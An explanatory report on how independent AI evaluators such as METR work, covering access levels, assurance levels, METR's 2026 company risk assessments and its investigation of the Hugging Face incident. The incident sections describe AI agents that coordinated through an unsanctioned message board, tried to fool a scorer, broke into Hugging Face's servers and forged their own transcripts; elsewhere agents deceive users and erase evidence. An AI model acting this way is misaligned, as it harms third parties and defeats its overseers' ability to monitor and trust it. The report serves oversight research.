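# Independent AI safety evaluators: how they are set up and what they can compel

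## What independent AI evaluators are and how their designs differ

An independent AI evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI company that examines the company's models or safety practices and reaches its own conclusions. AI companies test their own models before release, but they profit from releasing them, and an outsider who sees only the published results cannot tell how hard the testers looked or what they left out. A handful of non-profits, including METR and Apollo Research, do most of the independent work, alongside government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that the specialised organisations have only a few hundred people working full-time on the most capable models.

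People use the words "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for at least four different jobs. An evaluation measures something about a model or the organisation that runs it. It may measure capability (what the model can do when set up and prompted well) or propensity (what it tends to do by default). Apollo Research, for example, tested how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved deceptively. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rates were low, but that Apollo worried the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

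An audit checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard. METR (2026) came close to an audit when it reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR calls this a review, but Brundage and colleagues count an earlier review of the same kind among the first real audits of an AI company.

An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. METR's *Featured Research* lists one from August 2026 on how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

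A red team tries to make a system or safeguard fail. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, along with design details and known weaknesses, so that the institutes could look for ways to get past the classifiers. If a red team finds no flaw, that is only weak evidence that none exists. An investigator has to establish what is true, even if it favours the company. The same staff can do all four jobs, and METR's have, so an organisation's name doesn't reliably indicate which kind of work it did.

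METR has been careful with the word "audit". Its team tested GPT-4 for OpenAI under the name of the Alignment Research Center, and did similar early work on Anthropic's Claude. Some people took this for auditing, so on 30 May 2024 Beth Barnes of METR wrote that nobody should consider METR to have audited either model. She described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the findings to affect the decision to release. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation, as OpenAI had acknowledged for GPT-4. The testers could not train that model further, and they never had the final version, which accepted longer inputs and was better at solving problems.

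### Five design questions

METR's objections to the label were about terms, not its testers' skill. Five questions about terms distinguish the kinds of evaluator.

1. Who appoints the evaluator? At present the company usually does. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring trouble in other industries.
2. Who pays? Philanthropy and the companies themselves fund most AI evaluators. METR accepts no compensation for its work with companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with model access and tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models.
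3. What can the evaluator see? For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that the public version omits and a draft of the company's internal review, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records.
4. Whom can the evaluator make answer? Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for that same review. METR, a private organisation, had no legal means of insisting on a reply.
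5. What can the evaluator publish? METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where the text notes it, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. A reader of most other evaluations has no such assurance. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them.

The answers are related. An evaluator that relies on a company for access to its next model has a reason to soften its report on the current one, even if the company pays it nothing and the contract allows full publication.

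### Where an evaluator's power comes from

Most evaluators rely on the company's consent, which it can withdraw. The access companies grant voluntarily can be extensive. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for example, describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies use them. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

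A contract binds an AI company to what it has agreed with an evaluator, for a fixed period and within a fixed scope. The company might promise a set number of weeks with a model, or the right to publish without its approval. An evaluator could in principle sue over a broken promise, but it may be reluctant to because it hopes to test the company's next model. Companies and evaluators negotiate these contracts individually and keep the terms confidential, so outsiders seldom know what the evaluator gave up. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for such evaluations.

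A statute removes the need for the company's agreement. Under European law, for instance, the European Commission can demand information from AI companies and test their models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a mixed form. Signing is voluntary, but signatories commit to external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, and those that comply are presumed to meet the EU AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

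The last source is an order from a court or agency to a particular company or person, such as a subpoena, which legally requires the recipient to hand over documents or give testimony. Such an order usually rests on a statute and adds a named recipient, a specific demand and a penalty for refusal. Legal authority of this sort is called compulsory power, whether it covers documents, testimony, premises or models. It does not guarantee that an evaluator sees more than it would through voluntary cooperation. A subpoena for documents works best when somebody already knows which documents to ask for, and a cooperative company may volunteer things that no lawyer would have thought to request.

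An evaluator that cannot compel access can still report that the company refused it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide. This works only if the contract lets the auditor report the refusal publicly.

### Levels of access

Black-box access, in the strict sense, lets an evaluator only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Charnock and colleagues use the term more broadly to include access to snapshots of the model from earlier in training, a "helpful-only" version without the training that teaches it to refuse, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model generates before it answers), and the ability to turn off the safety classifiers. These help an evaluator check whether a model that declines a dangerous request lacks the ability to carry it out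 or has only learned to refuse.

Black-box testing cannot cover every possible input or reliably catch rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who tries that prompt 1,000 times has slightly less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it.

Grey-box access, a partial view of the internals, helps with this. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Adding them up over a whole answer gives the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce that answer, so the evaluator can calculate the one-in-10,000 figure for a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. Charnock and colleagues also place fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator chooses, at this level. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities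 that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better upper bound on what the model could do if misused.

White-box access is permission to examine or modify a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and its activations, the values it computes as it runs. An evaluator with this access can attack the model by altering its internal state instead of searching for a prompt that works, or check the activations for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, are very hard to find without access to the internals, even for someone who has the full training dataset. The evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed commercial model.

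Employee-level access lets evaluators use systems, read documents and question staff much as the company's own researchers can. They can check who approved a release, which warnings those people had read, whether staff follow the written policy, and whether there are models the evaluators were not told about. Examining a model's weights would not reveal who approved its release or what warnings they had read. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, listed documentation, data, code and information about how a company makes its decisions among the things evaluators need. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for a period, are the natural candidates for employee-level access. This access need not include the weights, which a company may keep from most of its own staff.

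The labels are not fully settled. Brundage and colleagues count access to the chain of thought as grey-box, but they put helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with training data, source code and company records. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that an evaluator had "grey-box access" unless they also see the list of actual permissions.

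Model access is also only part of what an evaluator needs. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model and time with it as separate matters, and combine the three into access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with the extras above | Minimal: for example the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
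| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial: for example the methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive: for example full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They interpret the EU Code of Practice's vague requirement for "appropriate" access as meaning at least AL1. The 20 days come from the Code. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week, well short of the lowest level's 20 days. A short window also makes other kinds of access less useful, because evaluators don't have time to read extensive internal results in a week, let alone build new tests around them.

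### What deeper access puts at risk

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. The model computes its scores for a whole vocabulary from a much shorter internal list of numbers, and someone who collects enough scores can work out the length of that list. An evaluator with white-box access might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even weights. Fine-tuning and classifier tests produce a record of what broke the safeguards, which would help an attacker if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

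Charnock and colleagues think a leak is unlikely and the risks are manageable. An evaluator can run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work on site under supervision. Other industries routinely use temporary accounts, access limited to what each person needs, activity logs and non-disclosure agreements. The argument seems persuasive for grey-box access, since companies have already offered much of it in some form. It is closer to a prediction for white-box access, since Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and Anthropic have tried a method of mutually protected testing on secure hardware, but so far only on small systems outside production.

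Non-disclosure agreements make a company willing to show evaluators more, but they also have a drawback that discussions of security tend to overlook. METR gave them as one reason for saying it had not audited any company. A well-drafted agreement has to protect the company's secrets while leaving the evaluator free to report its conclusions.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader should have in a finished audit. They are separate from access levels, which describe what an evaluator receives. An AAL doesn't rate a company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the company's safeguards are terrible.

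| Level | What it requires | What the auditor can catch | What a reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access through an interface to several versions of one system; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Most of what the company says; that it conceals nothing |
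| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least; grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas the auditor samples | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
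| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks; tamper-evident logs; hardware inspection; unannounced visits by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a wholly new way of evading the checks |

The important difference is between the second level and the third. Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes and sloppiness but are poor at finding fraud. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through an interface produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion covers one system for a short time. The company might be using a riskier model internally, or might change the tested model the following week. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the tested model is the one customers get.

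The January 2026 AAL proposal describes AAL-1 as achievable immediately and recommends it as the minimum for all developers near the leading edge, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with the technology of the day. Its cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Some of its authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work if companies adopted the scheme. Nobody has yet shown that higher-level audits find more of the faults that matter, though it would be surprising if they did not.

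From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, funds administered by a regulator and an industry-wide levy as possible sources, but don't choose among them because there is so little evidence on how well any of them works.

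## METR's risk assessment of four AI companies in 2026

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks, such as writing and running software, largely on its own. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It published its findings on 19 May in the Frontier Risk Report. METR called the exercise a pilot, and had no established template to follow when it agreed terms with the companies.

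### The terms of the pilot

Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. Some companies privately told METR about incidents where their agents had misbehaved.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could have details removed or anonymized. After that, METR wrote the public report on all four.

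The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, having told them that it was giving notice rather than asking permission. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR conceded more to the companies on other terms. A company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies, and says the pilot was not designed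 to provide robust accountability.

In the report's "redaction summary statement", METR assures readers that nothing important to the conclusions is missing without a note. This is useful because METR had seen the material withheld from readers. But the statement doesn't show how much each company removed, and METR acknowledges that its judgments of importance were subjective and that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. The statement also can't cover anything a company never showed METR. It applies only to METR's question, so a reader who wants to know which company had the weakest monitoring can't assume that the missing details are unimportant.

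Donations fund METR, and its rule against accepting compensation applied to the pilot. But METR uses the access and tokens it gets from companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them after a dispute could disrupt that other work as well as METR's next evaluation.

Social ties, like money, could bias an evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to count as independent. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Such ties do not show that METR softened a particular finding, but they matter more when readers cannot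 check the evidence themselves.

### Whether agents could start a rogue deployment

METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, or what harmful actions the agents were capable of, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and information from the companies about their own use of agents. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. They did best where progress was easy to check, and METR found them much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

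METR assessed motive by looking at what agents had done in practice. Its report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes a case in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and then added code to erase the evidence. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

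METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. A good score on such a benchmark is hard to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that training may simply have taught the models to game the tests.

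Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. Their monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality, and a METR researcher working inside Anthropic found weaknesses. The most advanced models still needed to reason in words to solve hard problems, so METR thought that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. It based this judgement on its own experiments, information about the models' architecture, and the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, though it had no power to make anyone give those statements under oath.

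METR concluded overall that internal agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but it did not give a probability. It was more confident that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR says its broad access let it state this second conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

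The limit still depends on the company making an effort, so it is much less informative about a company that is not looking for a rogue deployment, or that notices one and treats it as a low priority. It also applies only to the models of February and March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months, two of which had passed by the time it published.

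### Why METR assessed companies and not releases

The usual practice had been to assess a single model at release. METR thinks periodic assessments of the whole company are much more promising for assessing misalignment risk. A company can put a new model to work on its own code long before releasing it, and the risk of a rogue deployment begins then. Testing at release misses that period, as well as any model the company never releases. The risk also depends on factors beyond any one model, such as how staff supervise their agents and what the monitoring software covers.

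A drawback of the schedule is that a company may adopt a much more capable model the week after an assessment ends. METR's solution is to repeat the assessment, but it cannot make a company agree to the next round.

### Reviewing Anthropic's own arguments

METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself, looking for flaws in Anthropic's arguments. It published a review of a pilot report in October 2025. In March 2026, it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR (2026) also assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

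A review published on 8 May was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) thought that a survey about use of the model, which Anthropic cited as part of its evidence, showed little because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate AI research before it could automate all of it.

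METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by then it had also evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The most useful finding of the review was that Anthropic had reached a defensible conclusion on inadequate evidence, which an evaluator would have hidden if it had published only whether it agreed with the company.

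Anthropic shared more non-public material for this review, and METR also reused what it had received for the March review, including Anthropic's answers to METR's earlier questions. METR says it tried to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced its view.

METR published two versions of its review because Anthropic planned to revise its report after the review. The original version covers the report METR received, and the updated version covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original to readers. Both versions have an appendix that explains how they differ, and METR promised a further update if Anthropic made other changes that affected its opinion. If METR had published only the updated version, Anthropic could have corrected its mistakes without the public learning that an outsider had found them.

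### The second exercise: August to October 2026

METR had tentatively planned a similar process for late in the year. In its second exercise, METR worked only with Anthropic and examined how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. The exercise ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR published the results on 5 November. This exercise was separate from METR's investigation of the July hacking incident.

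METR had much more access than in the pilot. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of this access, which covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used to train them, data on the efficiency of algorithms, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, and two Anthropic researchers met its team frequently. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to share relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

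METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that AI assistance to researchers probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In May, it had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility.

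The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

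The exercise also supports METR's case for assessing companies. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5, but METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

METR published a second report the same day, after comparing the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic had issued in August. It said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The terms let METR criticise Anthropic in public but not show most of its reasons. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages on the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

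| | Pilot, February to March | Second exercise, August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed METR? | METR ran it with four companies that agreed to join | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who paid? | METR's donors | METR's donors |
| What could METR see? | The best internal models, with their reasoning, and information on how companies used and monitored them | Detailed research data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews |
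| Whom could it make answer? | Nobody | Nobody |
| What could it publish? | Its own report, without non-public details the companies held back; they removed little that mattered to its conclusions | Its conclusions, and whether they relied on redacted evidence; Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

The companies' right to redact non-public information was much the same both times. Anthropic used it far more heavily in the second exercise, probably because METR had seen far more sensitive material. METR had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, according to the German translation in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026). In the same translation, METR concedes that the public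 must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster. This argument is partly persuasive, because faster development would worsen the risk METR was worried about. But Anthropic made the decision to redact them itself, in the same month that it planned to sell shares to the public.

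### What a company can still refuse

The pilot's weakest term allowed companies to withdraw without public disclosure. METR prepared the private reports before the companies approved any disclosures, so a company could have read its own results and then withdrawn. This option was most useful to the company with the most to hide. Readers cannot tell from the list of four participants whether a fifth started and left. Amazon and xAI have both given METR access and tokens, but neither is on the list, and METR could not require them to explain why.

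Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference from a refusal, but that cannot work here because outsiders would not know that a company had refused. METR could fix this by naming every participant at the start, though some companies might then decline to join. It evidently judged that a pilot with a weak exit rule was better than no pilot. That seems reasonable for a first attempt, but the rule would be a poor one for a permanent system.

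Redaction raises a different problem, because the public knows that evidence is missing but cannot judge how much it matters. Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for people to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. A financial auditor can say "we checked and it's fine" because people know what the checking involves. In METR's second exercise, even researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence that the public could not see.

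Evaluators also have to make the case for publication. Someone who had just run a months-long process of this kind objects, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, that evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. In October, METR proposed a list of questions about internal AI development that the public needs answered, along with a plan for how developers could work with it to produce and share the evidence, though the plan still needs their consent.

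Thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to read METR's full report. The subpoena would be unusually easy to write because METR has already said that the document exists and roughly how long it is.

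## Invited and compelled investigations of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep each one isolated from the rest. Many tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, the system from which they downloaded software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, starting with a malicious dataset and soon running their own code on its servers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra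 and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events from the agents' records.

OpenAI invited those three investigators. State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and legislators in two countries have since looked into the same incident or related ones, and they have legal powers that METR lacks. The incident is therefore a rare chance to compare what a company gives an invited investigator with what it gives a government that can demand answers.

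### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed terms with the investigators on 29 July, and the investigation started that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them under contract to METR. The three took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

The investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI supplied about 285 agent transcripts for that visit, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. It had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators wrote a first report and raised questions about how OpenAI had put the dataset together, and OpenAI invited them back for a second visit on 5 and 6 August. Their second report still listed gaps in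 the evidence. OpenAI then invited them for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were already in the first set, so the investigators saw about 1,300 in all.

The larger set mattered because a search for signs of an intrusion mostly finds agents that took part, so it can't show how many stayed out. With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. To check whether the set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself, since many transcripts had small pieces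 missing.

The investigators could not run the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said that even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI also set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. The terms excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's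 own investigation and planned repairs.

The dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out two things OpenAI had described in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

The second exclusion also weakened the findings that were in scope. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on a cluster of machines running Artifactory, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that any agent had altered the board enough to matter, but they had no transcripts from those later days and did not check.

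### What the investigators found

OpenAI had announced the incident on 21 July. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's first account, an AI agent escaped an isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI later wrote a fuller report that drew partly on the outside investigation. The investigators did not see the report before publication or confirm its claims.

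Their own report adds to OpenAI's first account by describing the agents' motive and how they organised themselves. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to forge the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. An agent that had seen a forged flag considered itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript and fail it. The agents then put most of their effort into fooling the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped its private data would show how the scorer worked. Finding solutions to their tasks seemed to be a lesser motive.

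The agents broke into another company to get around a check that OpenAI had never set up. The forged flags would apparently have passed.

One agent acted as a coordinator and issued roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It had other agents recruit volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, and a few questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One refused to take part. When an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means tricking a person into granting access. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

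The agents developed ways to make their own transcripts show one command while the system ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained such forgeries. The investigators noticed only obvious small tests and acknowledged that a skilful forgery would be harder to see. An investigator with a subpoena would face the same difficulty, because the agents would already have had a chance to falsify the records the company handed over.

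The investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the evidence, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack also ran. The analysis agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They expected their report to contain errors they had not caught, and their figures are best read as estimates.

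### Redactions and the next invitation

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the published report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100, and they paraphrased some of those they couldn't quote. OpenAI also removed details of how the internal model was trained and used, and of how often the agents' environments crashed and reset. The published report opens with METR's usual statement summarizing the redactions.

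OpenAI gave feedback beyond the redactions, and the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they say they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction.

This admission is unusually candid, and it gives sceptics reason to doubt the report. The company under investigation chose the dates, agreed to questions about its agents but not its managers, supplied the evidence and edited the result. The investigators also wanted to be invited back. Gyges had already objected to METR's closeness to Anthropic, and the footnote shows that the investigators felt a similar pressure at OpenAI. Readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that pressure.

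Wijk and colleagues reply that they stand by their substantive claims despite these trade-offs. They praise OpenAI for bringing them in while its own investigation was still under way, answering questions openly and sharing more data when they asked. They also think punishing a company for sharing information would leave the public knowing less about the next incident.

The record supports much of this defence. OpenAI could have ended the work after two days and let the investigators publish from the 285 transcripts. Instead, it tripled the length of the visit and gave them a dataset that they could test for completeness. The published findings are also unflattering. But the defence answers a complaint about access to the agents' records, and the sceptic's stronger objection is about which questions were investigated. OpenAI could face legal liability over whether it should have noticed the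 attack sooner and whether its managers had ignored earlier warnings, and more data on the agents' reasoning would not have answered either question.

### Subpoenas and civil investigative demands

American agencies can pursue those questions without an invitation. A state attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena before filing any lawsuit. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses either one, the agency generally has to ask a court to order compliance, and the company can argue there that the demand is too broad. The company faces a serious penalty only if it disobeys the court, which can then hold it in contempt.

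| Inquiry | Legal instrument | Who must answer | If the company refuses | What the inquiry made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, August | Subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act | OpenAI | The state can ask a court to enforce it | The subpoena's 16 requests |
| Fifteen states, led by Iowa | Joint request for information and preservation of records | OpenAI, though only by choice | No direct penalty; destroying records can bring sanctions in a later lawsuit | The states' accusations |
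| California, September to November | Investigative subpoenas, then a lawsuit | OpenAI | Court order, then contempt | A complaint containing allegations, including the figure of over 80 incidents |
| FTC, October | Civil investigative demands | OpenAI and Anthropic, with other organisations to follow | Court order, then contempt | Confirmation of the demands |

Of these demands, only Alabama's has a full list of requests that is public. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's subpoena, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation* (2026), orders OpenAI to identify everyone involved in the intrusion or the testing that led to it, and to hand over all related documents. It also covers any other time an OpenAI agent broke into a computer system. OpenAI must preserve relevant records, and if it has destroyed a document, it must name the person responsible and give the reason. Whoever compiles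 the response must include an affidavit of compliance. METR could also ask OpenAI for nearly all of this, but could not compel the company to explain a missing document.

The subpoena shows how much an investigator with legal powers still depends on public information. It defines the intrusion by reference to OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical report. Four of its 16 requests quote OpenAI's post or a Reuters article, including one about agents that reportedly left notes for future versions of themselves. Alabama issued the subpoena on 20 August, six days before METR and Redwood published, so it contains no specific request about the message board or the forged transcripts. Its request for "all Documents" about the intrusion is broad enough to include them, but the state's lawyers would have to find them among all the documents produced.

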